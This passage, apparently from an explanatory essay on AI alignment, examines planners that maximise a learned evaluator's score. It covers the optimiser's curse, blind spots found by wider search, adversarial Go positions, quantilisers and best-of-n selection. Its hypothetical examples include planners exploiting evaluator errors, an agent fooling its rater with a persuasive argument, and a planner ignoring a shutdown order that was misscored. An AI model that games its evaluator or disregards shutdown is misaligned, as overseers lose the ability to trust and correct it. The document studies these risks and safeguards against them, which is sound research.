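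But the mixed network still often misjudged the rings. Ju and colleagues had both networks predict which player would own the points on the board at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for white to 1 for black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Predicting 0 everywhere, which favours neither player, would give an error of 1. They also did not train a new opponent against the mixed network, which is the test that each of the earlier defences failed.

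## Whether a planner should maximise an evaluator's score

KataGo overrates positions with rings, but these seldom arise unless an opponent sets them up. A planner that picks whichever option an evaluator scores highest favours overrated options even without an opponent, and even if the evaluator is right on average. The damage depends on the kind of errors the evaluator makes and on how many options the planner compares.

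### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a company estimates the value of several projects and funds the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest one is probably too high, because overestimating a project's value makes the company more likely to choose it. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

A simple model gives an idea of its size. Each option's score is its true value plus an error, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the best of 1,000 scores averages about 4.6. True values and errors vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high score, and the chosen option's true value averages only about 2.3.

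Choosing by score still works well in this model. A random option is worth 0 on average, and the best-scoring of a million is worth about 3.4. The curse makes the planner overestimate its choice, but the choice keeps improving as the planner searches more options.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to correct each score for the likely error. If true values and errors are normal and average zero, the corrected score is

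score × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. In the model both are 1, so the correction halves every score. The planner picks the same option as before but now expects 2.3 from it.

The correction changes the choice only if the evaluator is more reliable on some options than on others. Suppose V is 1, option A scores 4 with an error variance of 1, and option B scores 5 with an error variance of 4. The corrected scores are 2 for A and 1 for B, so the planner should pick A. This requires knowing the error variance for each kind of option. For the drawing agent, someone would have had to know in advance how much less reliable Inception-v3 was on scribbles than on photographs. If the assumed variances are far too low for some options, a wide search will tend to find those options, because their corrected scores can be too high.

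### When more search makes the choice worse

Blind spots differ from the normal errors in this model. Suppose that one option in a million is worth 0, no better than a random pick, but gets the highest possible score. The planner chooses such an option whenever it comes across one. The chance of this is 0.1% if it compares 1,000 random options and 63% if it compares a million. The table adds these blind spots to the model with normal errors.

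| Options compared | Average value without blind spots | Chance of meeting a blind spot | Average value with blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.001% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.1% | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1% | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 9.5% | 2.8 |
| 1 million | 3.4 | 63% | 1.3 |
| 10 million | 3.7 | Over 99.99% | 0.0 |

More search helps up to about 55,000 options and then makes results worse. At that peak, the chance of finding a blind spot is only about 5%. A developer who tested the planner with 10,000 options would almost certainly see good choices and steady improvement, with no sign that ten million options would make the planner useless. If the blind spots were harmful instead of worthless, the peak would come sooner. With a value of −1,000 for each, the best number of options to compare would be only a few hundred.

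If an evaluator is never wrong by more than b, the option with the highest score is worth at most 2b less than the best option, however many options there are. The evaluator can overrate the chosen option by at most b and underrate the best one by at most b, so if the gap were larger than 2b, the best option would have scored higher. But hardly anyone can prove such a bound for a learned evaluator over every input that a search might reach.

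Evaluator errors can also be common. Robometer could hardly distinguish successes from wrong-drawer failures, so comparing more of the robot's attempts would quickly rule out the obvious failures but not reliably rule out the wrong-drawer ones.

More search helps as long as the highest scores go mainly to options of high value. It starts to do harm when the evaluator's largest errors exceed the differences in true value between good options, and the search is wide enough to find options with those errors. The table probably understates the danger from guided search, which can follow rising scores to a blind spot that random draws would almost never hit.

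### The argument against maximising evaluations

Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, conclude that nobody should build capable planners that maximise an evaluator's output. Their argument has four premises:

1. A planner that maximises an evaluator's output keeps the plan with the highest output, and applies no other test. If the evaluator estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, the planner looks for high estimates. It produces diamonds only if the estimates are right.
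2. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.
3. People will not be able to build an evaluator that is accurate across all of these plans, so some bad plans will score higher than every good one.
4. A sufficiently capable planner will find one of those bad plans.

Proponents illustrate the argument with two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, while the other cares only about choosing the plan that his mother would rate most highly. At first they behave alike. But as the second child gets cleverer, he finds ways to raise her rating that are unrelated to schoolwork, such as spending time near a teacher she happens to like. In the extreme case, he finds an argument so persuasive that she would give any plan containing it the highest rating.

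Having a planner maximise an evaluator's score also sets two parts of the same system against each other. The planner searches for anything that scores highly, and the evaluator has to avoid being fooled by what it finds. Critics of this design consider it wasteful even if the evaluator is never fooled.

The argument applies only to planners whose whole aim is a high score from an evaluator. It doesn't rule out training a system on scores, since the system may not end up aiming at them. It also doesn't rule out comparing a few plans and taking the best, if the planner has other aims. The argument holds even if the planner doesn't tamper with the evaluator, which may be only a calculation inside the planner.

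Proponents add that simple goals are no safer than complicated ones, because an evaluator that judges whether a plan will plant flowers must be robust to the same search as one that judges whether a plan is good for humanity. They make an exception for an evaluator that gives 1 to a single plan written in advance and 0 to everything else. Search can't exploit this evaluator, but the designer has already done the planning.

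The third premise needs the most support, and a large plan space is not enough to establish it. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, yet a correct proof checker will reject every text that isn't a valid proof. The premise is much more plausible for evaluators that rely on learned patterns or human judgement, and the fooling images are good evidence for it in those cases. A large space isn't necessary either, since programs of only nine letters fooled Gupta and Adami's classifiers.

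The fourth premise depends on how the planner uses the evaluator. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers "helper" models, which help to train or check a main system. It argues that the main system is more likely to exploit a helper if it gets its training signal from the helper or understands its own situation. Exploitation is less likely if the main system's goal is largely independent of the helper's output, for example when the helper only inspects the system's internal workings for unintended goals. The main system's abilities and computing resources also matter.

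On this account, the same model could be a poor target for a planner to maximise but a useful check on its plans. The check is useful only if people respond to a rejected plan by finding out what went wrong. If a developer discards each rejected plan and generates another, the check becomes part of the search. Suppose the check wrongly passes one bad plan in 1,000. A planner that produces only bad plans will get one past it after 1,000 attempts on average.

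Even if all four premises hold, they show only that the planner will choose a bad plan, not necessarily a dangerous one. The drawing agent's errors just produced scribble. One critic also argues that an evaluator inside the planner can be exploitable whether or not the setting is open-ended or the actions are dangerous. Defenders reply that real-world plans can mislead an evaluator in more ways than positions in a computer game can. For example, a plan could play on a particular person's fears. This makes errors more likely in open-ended settings, but the claim that they would be catastrophic needs a separate argument.

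### Whether planners can do without maximisation

Critics object that planning may be too useful to give up. Many programs generate several plans and keep the best, or use tree search, and critics know of no safer method that works as well. They would keep the planner and look for an evaluator that doesn't reward disastrous plans. Also, if planners that maximise outperform those that don't, cautious developers may lose out to less cautious competitors.

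Defenders answer that maximising over all plans is a poor way to plan anyway. People going to a shop think of two or three routes, and spend most of their effort deciding what is worth considering. A planner could similarly predict what a search method would return before using it. It might predict that trying every plan would return one that fools its evaluator, and so choose another method.

This answer assumes that the planner can judge search methods more reliably than it judges plans. Critics also point out that even a list of only two or three plans will contain the same errors if the process that produced it selected strongly for high scores. A short list drawn from plans that people have already tried would be safer, but it would exclude new ideas.

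Another suggestion is to replace strict maximisation with a softer rule, since a planner that always takes the plan with the highest estimated score is partly selecting for noise in its estimates. For example, it could choose each plan with the probability that softmax gives it. But this makes little difference when the scores are far apart. If an evaluator wrongly scores ignoring a shutdown order 20 points above obeying it, a planner using softmax would obey only about twice in a billion choices.

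### Evaluators that improve or refuse

An evaluator can refuse to score a plan. One critic imagines an evaluator made up of people with 5,000 years to judge a plan. They could spend the first 4,999 years improving their abilities and tools, and return an error message without reading the plan if they still felt unsure. Defenders reply that the decision to refuse is part of the evaluator and has to be reliable too, because the planner will choose any misleading plan that the evaluator fails to refuse.

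Refusal could still help a great deal. If an evaluator refused 99.9% of the blind spots in the earlier model, the rate of remaining blind spots would fall from one in a million to one in a billion. A random search could then compare 1,000 times as many options for the same risk. But adding just three steps with ten possible actions each would also multiply the number of plans by 1,000, which could cancel that gain, and a guided search might cancel it sooner.

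Critics also mention committees that award grants. Applicants have an incentive to write whatever gets a high rating, but nobody concludes that judging applications is hopeless. Committees know about this danger and make their procedures harder to exploit. Defenders agree that committees should do this, because the applicants exist whatever the committee does. But a designer starting from scratch would be unwise to build an applicant whose only aim was a high rating.

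The comparison also depends on relative ability. A committee usually copes because its members know roughly as much as the applicants and can check what happened to earlier grants. Some people hope to preserve this balance by improving the evaluator whenever the planner improves, since judging a plan is often easier than inventing one. Defenders think this advantage disappears when the planner knows how the evaluator works and designs plans to mislead it. The Go experiments suggest they may be right, since retrained opponents that otherwise play badly kept beating improved versions of KataGo.

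### Agents that aim at the goal itself

If high evaluations are the wrong target, the obvious alternative is an agent that, like the first child, cares about the work itself. Critics reply that such an agent must also search, since it has to imagine plans, predict their results and prefer some to others, and that it can also go wrong. People do all this and still fall for scams and join destructive cults. An agent that thought far more than people do would have more chances to come up with dangerous ideas.

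Defenders accept that such agents make mistakes. They claim that the agent has a reason to avoid plans that deceive it, because it gains nothing from them by its own standards, whereas an agent that aims at high evaluations has no such reason. They also note that in many scams and cults, other people had shaped the ideas to be persuasive. The critics answer that some destructive ideologies came from people sincerely trying to work out difficult questions for themselves.

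The first child's mother might also accidentally teach him to value difficult work instead of working hard. He might then keep taking harder courses and getting worse grades. Critics therefore think that having slightly wrong values and exploiting a slightly wrong evaluator are similar risks for an agent. Defenders think the first risk is smaller, because an agent that cares about roughly the right thing will still do some of it, whereas a planner that finds an error in its evaluator may do none.

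Whether that is true depends on the size of the mistake, which nobody has measured. The image experiments can't settle it, because their searches optimised only the score. In one long exchange, a critic and a defender came to agree that the argument applies to an agent that maximises an idealised measure of human approval, but not to one that uses an internal score to compare a few plans. They still disagreed about which kind of agent would be easier to make safe.

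Critics also point out that developers would need good evaluators even for the second kind, both to train it and to notice if it learned the wrong values. So the argument is not a reason to stop improving evaluators.

### Quantilisers

A planner can also use an evaluator's scores without maximising them. One simple method is to pick at random among the options that score above a threshold, but this works badly when false successes outnumber real ones. For example, a random pick from all the nine-letter programs that Gupta and Adami's main classifier accepts would almost never be a replicator.

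A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, also chooses at random, but from a distribution that its designers already trust. It works as follows:

1. Choose a base distribution of options, such as the plans that careful people would make for the task.
2. Rank the options by the evaluator's score.
3. Keep the highest-scoring options that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution's probability.
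4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its probability in the base distribution.

The options that remain after step 3 have a total probability of q, so dividing each one's probability by q makes them add up to 1. An option with probability p in the base distribution therefore ends up with a probability of at most

p / q

With q = 0.01, an option that occurs once in a million in the base distribution has at most a one in ten thousand chance of being chosen. This limit holds however much the evaluator overrates the option.

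The same limit applies to harm. If options from the base distribution cause £1 of damage on average, the quantiliser's choices cause at most £100 on average at q = 0.01. This holds even if nobody knows which options are harmful or what kind of harm they might do.

A score-weighted distribution gives a similar guarantee if the scores are bounded. When they lie between 0 and 1 and the weight on the score is λ, no option's probability can rise by a factor of more than exp(λ), which is about 100 for λ = 4.6. There is no such guarantee for unbounded scores. A quantiliser uses only the ranking of the options, so its guarantee holds even when the scores are unbounded.

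The table applies quantilisers to the earlier model, in which a blind spot occurs once in a million options.

| q | Average value | Highest chance of choosing a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 2.8 | 1 in 100 |

A smaller q gives better choices on average but a weaker guarantee. The limit of p/q also applies to good options, so a quantiliser is unlikely to choose a brilliant option that is extremely rare. For example, about one in 150 million nine-letter programs is a replicator. If the base distribution is random nine-letter programs and q = 0.01, the chance of choosing a replicator is at most one in 1.5 million, even with a perfect evaluator.

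The guarantee therefore gives little protection unless the base distribution is good. If 2% of the base distribution's options are harmful, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could choose a harmful one every time, because harmful options could fill the top 1%. Random pen movements would be a poor base for the drawing agent, since hardly any of them draw an animal. A model trained on people's sketches would be better, though it would be less likely to produce a new way of drawing a meerkat.

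The guarantee also covers only one choice. At a risk of one in ten thousand per choice, 10,000 independent choices have a 63% chance of including at least one blind spot. Applying a quantiliser separately to each step of a plan is worse, because with q = 0.5 at each of 100 steps, a particular sequence of actions could become 2^100, or about 10^30, times as likely as under the base distribution. The designer should apply the quantiliser to whole plans. The plans must also be sampled from the base distribution, which rules out a tree search that steers towards high scores.

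### Choosing the best of n outputs

An even simpler method is best-of-n, which Ma and colleagues call random search. It generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. An option is at most n times as likely to appear among n outputs as in a single output, so best-of-n can make it at most n times as likely to be chosen. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit as a quantiliser with q = 0.01.

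In the earlier model, the best of 100 is worth about 1.8 on average, and the quantiliser's choice about 1.9. No other method with the same limit has a higher average score than the quantiliser, because it gives the top options as much extra probability as the limit allows. But it needs more outputs. In practice, a program might generate 10,000, keep the best 100 and pick one of those at random. Taking the single best of the 10,000 would raise the average value to about 2.7, but could result in choosing a blind spot 100 times as often.

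The value of n at which over-optimisation begins depends on which quality the user cares about. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, choosing images by their aesthetic score raised the overall rating Gemini gave them but made textures match the prompts less well.

The turning point also varies between tasks. Among Gibson and colleagues' random BigGAN images, errors were common for some pairs of classes and absent for others, so a value of n that is safe for one pair could easily be too large for another. Whether an error gets the highest score also depends on how highly the classifier scores the correct images.

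A developer could look for the turning point by increasing n and having people, or a slower and better evaluator, judge the chosen outputs. This will reveal common errors but can miss rare ones. If the developer checks 10,000 random outputs and finds no blind spots, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. To keep the chance of meeting a blind spot below 5% at that rate, the system should compare no more than about 170 outputs at a time.
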